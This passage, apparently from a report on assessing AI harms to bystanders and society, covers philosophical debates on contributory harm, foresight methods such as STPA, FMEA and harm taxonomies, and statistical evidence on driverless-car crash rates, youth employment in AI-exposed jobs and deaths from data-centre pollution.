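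Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also distinguishes the quantity that people add to, such as water in the cart, from the outcome that matters, such as relief from thirst. The number of machine-written articles online is a quantity of the first sort, so an assessor who counts them hasn't yet shown that anyone is worse informed.

All three philosophers accept that the victims suffer. They disagree about what to tell each contributor, so their dispute gives an assessor no reason to leave out a diffuse harm. The dispute also matters less for companies than for users, because a user sends one query while the company answers all of them. The company is therefore more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who can't excuse himself by saying that each turn of the switch did little harm. A company could make that excuse only when several companies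 contribute to the same harm.

### If a rival would have done the same

A company in that position may argue that its competitors would have caused the harm anyway. This claim about the baseline has a respectable moral theory behind it. Parfit proposes that an act harms people only if they end up worse off than they would have been if the agent had acted differently. The same test applies to benefits. If someone else is certain to save J's life, and only you can save K's arm, you should save K's arm, because J will live whatever you do.

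The rule is stricter than it may look, because it applies to benefits as well as harms. If a search company disregards the harm its AI summaries do to newspapers because a rival's summaries would have hurt them just as much, it must also disregard the time its summaries save readers, since the rival's would have saved them that time too.

Parfit saw that the rule goes wrong when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, then he would still have died if X had not fired. By the rule, X did not harm him, and neither did Y. Two search companies could reach the same result in their assessments. If either company's summaries would be enough to close a local newspaper, each company could correctly find that its rival's summaries alone would have closed it, and so record no harm even though the newspaper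 has closed.

Parfit's remedy is to ask which people do the harm together. He defines this group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The group includes X and Y but not Fred Astaire, even though the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

This definition doesn't pick out a single group when there are more contributors than the harm requires. In *Reasons for Action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg describe three neighbours with boats on a fragile lake. The lake dies if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint, and all three use it. Any two neighbours could have saved the lake by switching paint, so there are three equally small groups. Parfit recognised this difficulty in a case of his own. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted that his further principles excluded the acts he wanted to include.

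Gunnemyr and Touborg propose that people have a reason to do whatever makes a good outcome more secure. One neighbour switching paint would not have saved the lake, but would have left it one change away from safety instead of two. In discussing a similar case, they concede that this depends on taking seriously the possibility of other people acting differently.

If that possibility is ruled out, the company's excuse is much stronger. Chappell (2020) argues in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* that when everyone else is certain to bring about the harm regardless, holding back is pointless and the fault lies with the others. Kagan accepts the same conclusion for his shopper. If 66 other chickens are certain to sell and the butcher orders in multiples of 25, buying a 67th changes nothing. Both are right when others' actions are certain, but a company deciding whether to launch a product can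 rarely be certain what its rivals will do. They may launch because it did, and then some of the harm they do is an effect of the company's own decision.

Dividing the total harm by market share can lead to bad decisions, because a company's share of the harm may differ from the amount it could prevent by stopping. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners who can be rescued if any four people stand on a platform. Four people are ready, and a fifth could go elsewhere and save ten others alone. If credit is split equally, the fifth person gets credit for twenty lives by joining the four and only ten by leaving, but joining saves no additional miners and the ten others die. Similarly, a company with a fifth of the market might prevent all of the harm by withdrawing its product, or none of it. Market share may still be a reasonable way to split a compensation bill.

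An assessor can deal with much of this by reporting two comparisons, one with a world that lacks this product and one with a world that lacks every product of its kind. The first shows what the company could change by itself, and the second shows what a regulator could change by acting on the whole industry. In the case of the two search companies, the harm, a closed newspaper, would appear only in the second comparison.

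### Why incident records miss diffuse harm

Both comparisons need data about whole populations, but incident databases collect single events. AIAAIC, one of the two databases that Li and colleagues used, also requires the event to be sudden. If a hundred firms each decide not to replace a junior employee, there is no sudden event for anyone to submit. A definition that admits a series of events, like the OECD paper's, would only partly help, because someone would first have to notice that a hundred unremarkable decisions form a series.

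Even if people submitted every small event, rating each one separately would miss the total harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of individual incidents. According to its notes, the scale therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. The tracker's lowest level, "Negligible", covers both tiny harms and incidents with no reported harm of the type in question, so no one could work out the total by adding up the ratings.

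An incident can also be a sign of longer-term harm. When an image generator trained on copyrighted art reproduces an artist's work, the copyright violation is a single event, while the fall in the value of human artists' work happens gradually over the following years. Li and colleagues coded only the shorter-term harm in such cases because they did not want to speculate about a technology that changes so quickly. That was sensible, but it means their counts are not evidence that the longer-term harm is small.

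Diffuse harm does get into the databases when it leads to something newsworthy, such as the magazines closing their portals. But this makes the record lopsided, because it omits the months of extra reading before the closures and the magazines that struggled but stayed open.

The gap may also skew estimates of who is harmed. Li and colleagues suggest that some cumulative harms, including weaker critical thinking from over-reliance on AI, psychological addiction and isolation, could fall largely on users. People who don't use generative AI bear most of the harm in the reported incidents, but they might not bear most of it overall if these slower harms turn out to be large.

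## How effects on society are foreseen before release

Incident databases miss most diffuse harm, and they record other harm only after it has happened. Assessors can prevent a harm only if they foresee it while the company can still change the system.

### Tests of outputs, users and wider systems

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts safety tests into three layers. Capability tests examine a system's outputs and components. Human interaction tests study people as they use the system or see what it produces. Systemic impact tests examine effects on the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

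In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and US share prices briefly fell. A company might want to know before release whether its image generator could do this kind of harm.

At the capability layer, testers can ask the generator for fake news photographs and rate how realistic they look, but these ratings don't measure whether the photographs would mislead anyone. Weidinger and colleagues point out that few people would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, however realistic it looked.

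At the human interaction layer, testers can show the pictures to volunteers and ask which ones they believe. These tests can detect harm to people who never use the generator. For example, there is evidence that labelling some content as fake makes people more likely to believe unlabelled content, which matters to a company that plans to label its own pictures. However, a small experiment can miss a small effect, and it can't show whether a newsroom would publish the picture.

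The systemic layer covers effects such as people coming to trust photographs less. Weidinger and colleagues accept that a company can anticipate such effects before release but can measure them only once many people use the system. Until then, the company has to rely on forecasts, small trials and comparisons with older technologies. A trial in one newsroom may give misleading results, because some effects disappear or reverse when everyone adopts the same tool. Forecasts are also incomplete. Economists can estimate which tasks in a job an AI system could do, but they can't tell from that whether the workers will get more done or lose their jobs.

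A company can run tests at all three layers at once, but few did at the time of the review by Weidinger and colleagues. In October 2023, they collected the published evaluations of generative AI and found that most tested capability and few tested the other two layers. They give developers the main responsibility for capability tests and say that governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study systemic impact. This division makes sense given each group's expertise, but it means a developer can complete all the tests it is best placed to run and still know very little about the effects on society.

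### Stakeholder maps and lists of harms

Assessors have to think of a possible harm before they can test for it, and one way to start is with the people a system may affect. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) distinguishes active stakeholders, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, from passive stakeholders, who have no part in that work but may be affected by the system. Passive stakeholders include people subject to the system's decisions, vulnerable groups and local communities.

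An assessor can list the stakeholders in the rows of a grid and the system's possible faults in the columns, then write in each cell how that fault could harm that stakeholder. This grid, called an ethical matrix, was first used to judge biotechnology in food production. It is useful mainly because blank cells are easy to see. An assessor who has written nothing in the row for local communities has to think of a harm or decide that there isn't one.

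Harm taxonomies can help to fill in the cells. A widely cited one by Renee Shelby and colleagues has five types of harm, which apply to hiring software as follows:

- Allocative harm: an applicant loses a job opportunity.
- Quality-of-service harm: a recorded interview works badly for people with certain accents.
- Interpersonal harm: the software exposes private information about an applicant.
- Representational harm: it reinforces a stereotype about who belongs in a profession.
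- Social system harm: it widens existing inequality between groups.

Only the last type is defined at the level of society, so a team that works down the list and stops early will mostly find harm to individuals and groups.

Abercrombie and colleagues offer a longer checklist, with nine main categories and 69 subcategories. They drew on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC database, had volunteers classify sample cases, and revised the definitions where the volunteers disagreed. The checklist deliberately focuses on near-term risks and documented harms, so it is good for remembering known harms but less useful for foreseeing new ones.

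These taxonomies list outcomes, but *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) lists six ways AI systems come to cause harm. The list is based on more than 200 incidents and was checked against a random sample of 200. Three of the six are intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks on a system. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting. Integration harm is probably the easiest to overlook in advance, because it can occur even when every part of the system works as its makers intended.

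### Impact assessments and consultation

An impact assessment is a set of questions that an organisation answers about a system's likely effects, usually before deploying it. An algorithmic impact assessment can cover effects on people, the economy and the environment. A fundamental-rights impact assessment, which the AI Act is set to require for some systems, focuses on rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

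An assessment's questions are only useful if someone answers them properly. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) examines Avola, rule-based software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The city had carried out both a data protection assessment and a fundamental-rights assessment, but its public register of algorithms listed only "Yes" for each, without findings. The city let the researchers read the rights assessment, which included a question about which error metrics the city had used. The answer was that "it happens", but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers attribute this to a lack of expertise or resources. People whom the city wrongly refuses benefits are bystanders to Avola, and without an error rate nobody can estimate how many there are.

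The researchers also asked outsiders what could go wrong. Two city employees, two people from the ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the city) and two from civil society organisations marked up maps of the system. An ombudsman employee suggested that official records might be out of date. A civil society participant noted that the register emphasises that caseworkers make the final decision but can't show the conditions in which they make it. The researchers used these comments to identify hazards they could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful refusals and the lack of a workable way to contest them.

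No welfare applicants took part; the researchers chose people who act on their behalf, partly because affected people often need technical or legal help to make a case. It is unclear how much the study missed by leaving applicants out. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States using 24 short scenarios. Participants came up with a wide range of risks. They were widely aware of failures that show up in a system's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures at earlier stages, such as in how developers collect data.

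Tantalaki and colleagues warn that experts may narrow the range of harms considered, and that lay people can point out everyday consequences that experts overlook. It therefore makes sense to ask affected people mainly about consequences and experts mainly about causes.

### Failure modes and losses

Two methods from safety engineering give this work more structure. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system into components or steps and list the ways each could fail. They then give each failure a "risk priority number", usually by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

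For example, an employer might buy software that scores job applications. If the part that reads dates on CVs misreads a date format, an applicant will appear to have less experience than they do. A team that rated this failure 7 for severity, 3 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection would give it a score of 7 × 3 × 6 = 126, and would normally deal with it before a failure that scored 40.

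Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works well when harm starts with a broken part. Engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that neural networks don't divide into parts like these. FMEA is also a poor fit for integration harm, which can occur without anything failing.

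System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with what people stand to lose. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it for AI and defines a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so the term covers far more than injury. In the paper's analysis of an image generator used for storyboards, the losses include loss of creativity and loss of diversity.

The hiring software can also illustrate STPA. The employer and its recruiter are operators, and an applicant who sends in a CV without choosing to deal with the software is a bystander.

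In the first step, the analysts list what each stakeholder could lose and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. They then draw a boundary around what somebody can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to roofers, who can put a fence around the roof they are repairing but not around the neighbour's. The boundary is especially important for harm to society. An employer controls its own shortlist, but if twenty employers buy the same software, they may all turn down the same people. The analysts therefore need a second boundary around the vendor that supplies all twenty, or they would list a loss that nobody in the analysis could prevent.

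The second step is to draw a control diagram, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The vendor trains the model, the employer sets the cut-off score and the recruiter decides whom to interview. If the employer requires recruiters to follow the scores, the software in effect controls the recruiter, even if the vendor advertises that humans make the decisions. The diagram would also show a gap in the feedback, since the employer finds out how well its new staff perform but never how well the rejected applicants would have done.

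In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. For each decision in the diagram, they ask what would happen if someone made it, failed to make it, made it too early or too late, or kept it in force for too long or too short a time.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why someone might take an unsafe action, then write a requirement to prevent it.

| | Bystander: one applicant | Society: the labour market |
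|---|---|---|
| Loss | A qualified person loses a fair chance at a job | People returning to work after caring for relatives lose access to an occupation |
| Hazard | The software marks down a career gap that has no bearing on the job | Many employers rely on the same scores and reject the same people |
| Unsafe control action | The recruiter doesn't open a low-scoring application | The vendor updates the model for every client without checking whom they all reject |
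| Loss scenario | The recruiter has an hour for 400 applications and must justify any departure from the scores | Each employer checks only its own rejections, and no contract requires the vendor to combine them |
| Safety requirement | A recruiter reads a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores | The vendor combines clients' results and reports how many returning carers all of them reject |

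The harm listed for society can occur without a malfunction, and each employer might pass an audit of its own hiring, so a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of one employer's software would probably miss that harm.

One weakness of STPA is that it doesn't focus on likelihood, so it gives a team little help in deciding which hazard to tackle first. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) note this in *Beyond the ML Model*, after trying both methods on a text-to-image product. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a related method for organisational decisions that does include likelihood. The time needed seems a smaller obstacle. In the text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one stage of development or use, though the team had first interviewed eight industry experts and run workshops with 15 artists. Both methods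 brought up social and ethical risks, though neither was designed to find them.

A bigger problem is that the analysts have to choose the losses. The main table in de Troya and colleagues' STPA of Avola lists three: denial of benefits, worsening performance and the inability to contest a decision. None is a loss to the population as a whole, although one stated aim of the Dutch national register is to increase trust in government. STPA can trace how a loss to society would come about once the analysts have listed it, but they still need a taxonomy or a consultation to identify it.

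### What developers and researchers leave out

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, tested foresight by comparing the risks listed in model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with what later went wrong. They looked at 461,181 cards as of July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. Most of these still had the template's request for details.

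The team used GPT-4o to sort the risks developers mentioned into seven categories, then compared them with 967 risks researchers proposed in earlier frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
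| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories, technical failures and the combined category of discrimination and toxicity, make up 81% of the risks in model cards but only 51% of incidents. Developers mostly wrote about what they could observe in their own models. They rarely mentioned malicious use, the main cause of harm in the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied, and when they hinted at it, they were sometimes too vague to help. One video model's card lists the risk as "outputs realistic faces", without specifying who might misuse the faces or against whom.

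Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use, but the evidence is weaker. People classified the researchers' risks by hand, while GPT-4o classified the incidents. When the team tried GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it wrongly assigned malicious use more often than any other category, in 32 cases, or about 3% of the total. A similar error could explain much of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents, but not the 18-point gap between developers and incidents. News coverage is biased towards deepfakes, which probably also inflates the incident figure.

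Model cards also have a narrower purpose than assessments of deployed products. Someone who shares a model on Hugging Face may not know that an employer will use it to sort applicants. This excuses some of the omissions, but it also means whoever deploys the model can't rely on its card for a list of harms to bystanders.

The comparison is much more useful for finding missed harms than false alarms. Developers have missed something if a kind of harm is common in incidents but rare in model cards. If a harm is common in researchers' frameworks but rare in incidents, the researchers may have been wrong, or it may be a kind of harm that incident databases don't record. Hoffmann's examples of such harms are AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking. That is a reasonable view,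 but their data can't confirm it.

### Language models that suggest harms

Some research teams now use language models to lengthen these lists. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card from other model cards and the AI Incident Database. The incidents should help the tool cover malicious use, which developers tend to forget. But the tool will tend to share the gaps in its two sources, neither of which has much about harm to whole populations.

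Tantalaki and colleagues instead asked both human participants and a language model to judge which harms could follow for each stakeholder in short scenarios. The researchers wrote each scenario about a hiring or disease-diagnosis system with some bias, such as one caused by unrepresentative training data. The answers varied with the setting and the bias, which is some evidence against using one fixed list of harms for every product. However, the answers show which harms seem plausible to people and a language model, not which ones occur. Because every scenario begins with a bias, the method is also unlikely to find harms from malicious use of an accurate system.

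Language models are cheap enough to run that they can fill every cell of a large grid, which few human teams would have the patience to do. They are less useful for deciding which entries to keep. Weidinger and colleagues warn that using one model to check another from the same family can amplify the blind spots they share. The same could happen if a company asked its chatbot to list the harms the chatbot might cause.

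### Whether the lists are speculation

Critics can fairly object that such lists are guesswork and have no natural end. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the UN's AI advisory body called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". An assessor could speculate, for example, that hiring software will lower the birth rate because parents who can't return to work will have fewer children. Long lists also take time to review, and assessors can overlook serious harms among fanciful ones.

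Tantalaki and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explore plausible impacts early, not to predict the future with certainty. On this view, assessors treat a list of impacts as a draft. They cut the entries that seem implausible, then revise the rest as evidence comes in.

Plausibility needs a stricter test than whether someone can imagine how a harm would happen, since the birth-rate story is easy to imagine. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace the path from a feature of the system to its effect on society, write down their assumptions, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands. Tracing the path makes long chains less persuasive. If a harm depends on five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%. Such an entry might still be worth keeping if the harm would be very large, but the assessor can't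 present it as likely.

Later evidence can rule out some entries more easily than others. If an employer fears that its software will misread foreign dates, a few thousand applications will show whether it does. But the absence of incidents is weak evidence about whether returning carers are losing access to an occupation. For such an entry, the assessor should write down before release which figure would change if the harm were real, such as the share of returning carers who find work in the occupation within a year. Someone also has to record that figure before the software arrives. Waiting for better evidence makes an assessment more accurate, but the technology is easiest to change early on, a trade-off that Weidinger and colleagues describe using a dilemma named after David Collingridge.

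## How effects on a population are measured after release

Once a product is in use, assessors can count what happens instead of forecasting it. But a count means little without a baseline, and baselines are harder to find when a harm is spread thinly across a population. Driverless taxis are the easiest case, because crashes are visible and human drivers on the same streets provide a baseline. Effects on hiring are harder to measure, and deaths from slightly dirtier air are harder still. Trends in news reports are the hardest to interpret, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

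### Injuries per million miles

Pedestrians and cyclists are bystanders to a driverless taxi. To find out whether it endangers them more than a human driver would, an analyst compares two rates:

rate ratio = (driverless crashes ÷ driverless miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.2 means 80% fewer crashes per mile.

The newest figures come from Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 and 65 such crashes over the same distance. Per million miles, Waymo's rate was 0.03 for pedestrians and 0.03 for cyclists, compared with an estimated 0.34 and 0.24 for human drivers.

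Waymo builds this benchmark from police records for the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because denser districts generally have more crashes. It also raises the count of human drivers' crashes, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the benchmark for pedestrians would fall to about 63, and Waymo's cars would still have had 89% fewer crashes.

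*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines Waymo's crash record from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes reported by all companies met that standard. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

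The crash counts for pedestrians and cyclists are too small to show whether Waymo's cars are safer for either group than human drivers. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had one such crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The rate ratios relative to human drivers are 0.24 for pedestrians (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69) and 1.19 for cyclists (0.38 to 3.69). The cyclist data are consistent with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers or more than three times as dangerous.

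Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance, but they use a much higher baseline. Human drivers had 0.08 crashes with pedestrians per million miles in the IIHS data, compared with 0.34 in Waymo's baseline. The table applies both baselines to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected on Waymo's benchmark | Expected at the IIHS rate for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
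| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 (Waymo 93% lower) | 23 (Waymo 69% lower) |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 (Waymo 86% lower) | 14 (Waymo 34% lower) |

The result for pedestrians holds with either baseline. The result for cyclists is less certain, because if 14 were the correct expected number, chance alone would produce nine or fewer about one time in eight. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate, since it accounts for where the cars drive. IIHS compares taxis in San Francisco with drivers across a region that includes Oakland, and doesn't correct for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo also counts injuries too slight for a police report, which biases the last column against its cars. Still, a reader who sees only "86% fewer" can't tell how much of that reduction comes from the choice of baseline.

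Counting injuries to pedestrians and cyclists avoids a bias in overall injury rates, which is that driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes of driverless and human-driven cars above a severity threshold and found that 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars may be a real benefit, but it doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists.

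The comparison also assumes that a human would otherwise have driven the same miles. Waymo claims that at least 841 people avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person in each of 841 prevented crashes. But without Waymo, some passengers would have taken a bus, and nobody would have driven some of the empty miles. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), from the street-safety advocacy site Streetsblog, cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

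The crash rate leaves out some kinds of harm. Streetsblog mentions taxis that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so a cyclist who swerved around a stopped taxi and fell would not be counted.

The method's main weakness is that it needs mileage. US companies must report crashes but not miles, so, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, nobody can work out how often other companies' cars crash. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and so can include every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times their share of human ones. This comparison can't show how often a company's cars crash, though, because doubling the number of crashes of every type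 would leave the mix unchanged.

### How a study can miss 100,000 cases

One crash with a pedestrian was too few for IIHS to draw a conclusion. The same problem is far worse for a harm that slightly raises a common risk. Suppose 1.0% of people have some illness, and a product that reaches 100 million people raises that to 1.1%. The product has caused 100,000 extra cases. To detect the rise, researchers need a group of people exposed to the product and a group who aren't, each of size *n*:

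n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of illness. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, known as its power. With rates of 0.010 and 0.011, the study needs about 163,000 people per group.

A study with 10,000 people per group would detect this rise only about one time in nine. Otherwise, it would find no significant effect, and the company could truthfully quote that result. Smaller effects require much larger studies because the required sample size is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between groups. If the product raised the rate to 1.05%, causing 50,000 cases, each group would need about 637,000 people.

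Doctors would not notice the harm either, since ten of every eleven exposed patients with the illness would have had it anyway.

When a product has 100 million users, researchers can easily find people who were exposed to it. It is harder to find unexposed people who are otherwise similar, and a larger sample can't make up for a bad match. If the unexposed group is a little younger, its illness rate might differ by a tenth of a percentage point for that reason alone. The researchers would then report a harm that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

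### Hiring in jobs that AI can do

When two groups differ from the start, researchers can compare how much each one changes. This method is called difference in differences:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other US colleges at different times over the next two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that had just gained access with answers at colleges that did not yet have it. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that other research finds for losing a job. The surveys covered students whether or not they had joined Facebook, so the estimate includes any harm to those who hadn't. It depends on the assumption that, without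 Facebook, mental health would have changed in the same way at both sets of colleges.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 without a staggered launch of this kind, so economists studying its effect on employment have to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with monthly records from ADP, a payroll company. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. The first version came out in August 2025, and the latest runs to June 2026.

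Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

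Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, but those figures came from a model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates explain the fall in job postings in AI-exposed occupations better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence is worth taking seriously. Postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had just begun its steepest series of rate rises in forty years, and exposed occupations are common in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for junior and senior jobs in these occupations also fell roughly in parallel,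 whereas one would expect junior postings to fall more if AI were replacing junior workers.

A general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

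*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replied that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In the August version of the main study, controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, so interest rates look like a weaker explanation than they did in January. The ageing argument is harder to dismiss, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar pattern in jobs that don't require a degree, where ageing should have less effect because more people start before 22.

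Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When the team controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves, from about 18 points to 9. The team argues that this control may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. But the smaller gap could also mean that something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The trend in the exposed occupations was also unsteady beforehand. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, of which roughly 13 reversed the pandemic boom.

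The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the August version, the same three economists trace the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The ADP clients in the sample are also larger than typical firms.

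Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and in earlier downturns. They add older workers to the comparison, which makes it a triple difference:

R = [log(young, exposed) − log(young, other)] − [log(older, exposed) − log(older, other)]

Each term is the number of people employed, and the result is the change in *R* over time. Comparing the age groups cancels anything that affects exposed industries equally at all ages. In government records up to the end of 2025, young employment changed by −0.143 in exposed industries and +0.082 in others, a difference of −0.225. The same difference for older workers was −0.047. Subtracting it leaves −0.178, a relative fall of about 16% in young employment in exposed industries.

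The same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −0.193 for 2008–09, and generative AI could not have caused either result. In those downturns, exposed industries also lost older workers, whereas in the recent episode they seem to have gained some, though that estimate is imprecise. Meng and Chen conclude that the evidence is consistent with young people having less access to exposed jobs but can't show that AI is the cause.

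Several sources show a fall in young people's share of jobs exposed to AI, so the fall is probably real. Its size is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about 2% to 19% depending on the data, period and controls. Nobody has established how much of the fall AI caused, so an assessor who recorded 19% as the harm from AI would be treating the largest estimate as a causal one.

### When everyone is exposed at once

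Braghieri and colleagues could compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. By late 2006 Facebook was open to anyone with an email address, so that comparison was no longer possible. ChatGPT never had a similar period of limited access, because it was available to people in many countries from the first day.

Researchers can still compare people who are more exposed to AI with people who are less exposed, but this misses whatever part of a harm both groups share. If AI reduced entry-level hiring by 5% in every occupation, a comparison between occupations would show an effect of zero. Similarly, Meng and Chen's formula cancels out any change that affects young and older workers in the same proportion.

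Comparisons can also exaggerate a harm when one group affects the other. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. The totals become 95 and 105. The measure that gives 19% for the ADP data would put the shortfall at almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. The five may well have preferred the exposed jobs, but an assessor would be wrong to read the figure as jobs lost.

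Without an unexposed group, researchers mostly have to rely on before-and-after figures for the whole population, which are a poor substitute. Occasionally, withdrawing a system creates such a group. Action by Italy's data protection regulator led to a block on ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which let economists compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries. This helps measure effects that reverse quickly, such as changes in how much code a programmer writes, but hardly helps with effects on a young person's career.

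### Deaths from data-centre pollution

An exposure and response model can estimate harm without its own comparison group because it uses results from earlier studies that had one. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *The Unpaid Toll* to estimate harm from air pollution caused by US data centres. Bystanders who breathe this pollution may live hundreds of miles from the data centre.

The calculation starts with the electricity that data centres use. The team estimated how much pollution comes from the power plants that supply it and from the diesel generators that data centres keep for emergencies. They then used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, to estimate where the pollution goes and how much illness it causes. For deaths, models of this kind typically use an equation like this one:

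extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔC))

ΔC is the rise in a pollutant's concentration. β is how steeply risk rises with concentration, and modellers take it from studies that followed large groups of people for years.

For example, suppose a region has 10 million adults, of whom 1%, or 100,000, die each year. If data centres raise the level of fine particles by 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre and β is 0.006, the model estimates 100,000 × 0.00006, or six extra deaths a year. No study of death records could detect them, because chance alone changes the annual total by hundreds.

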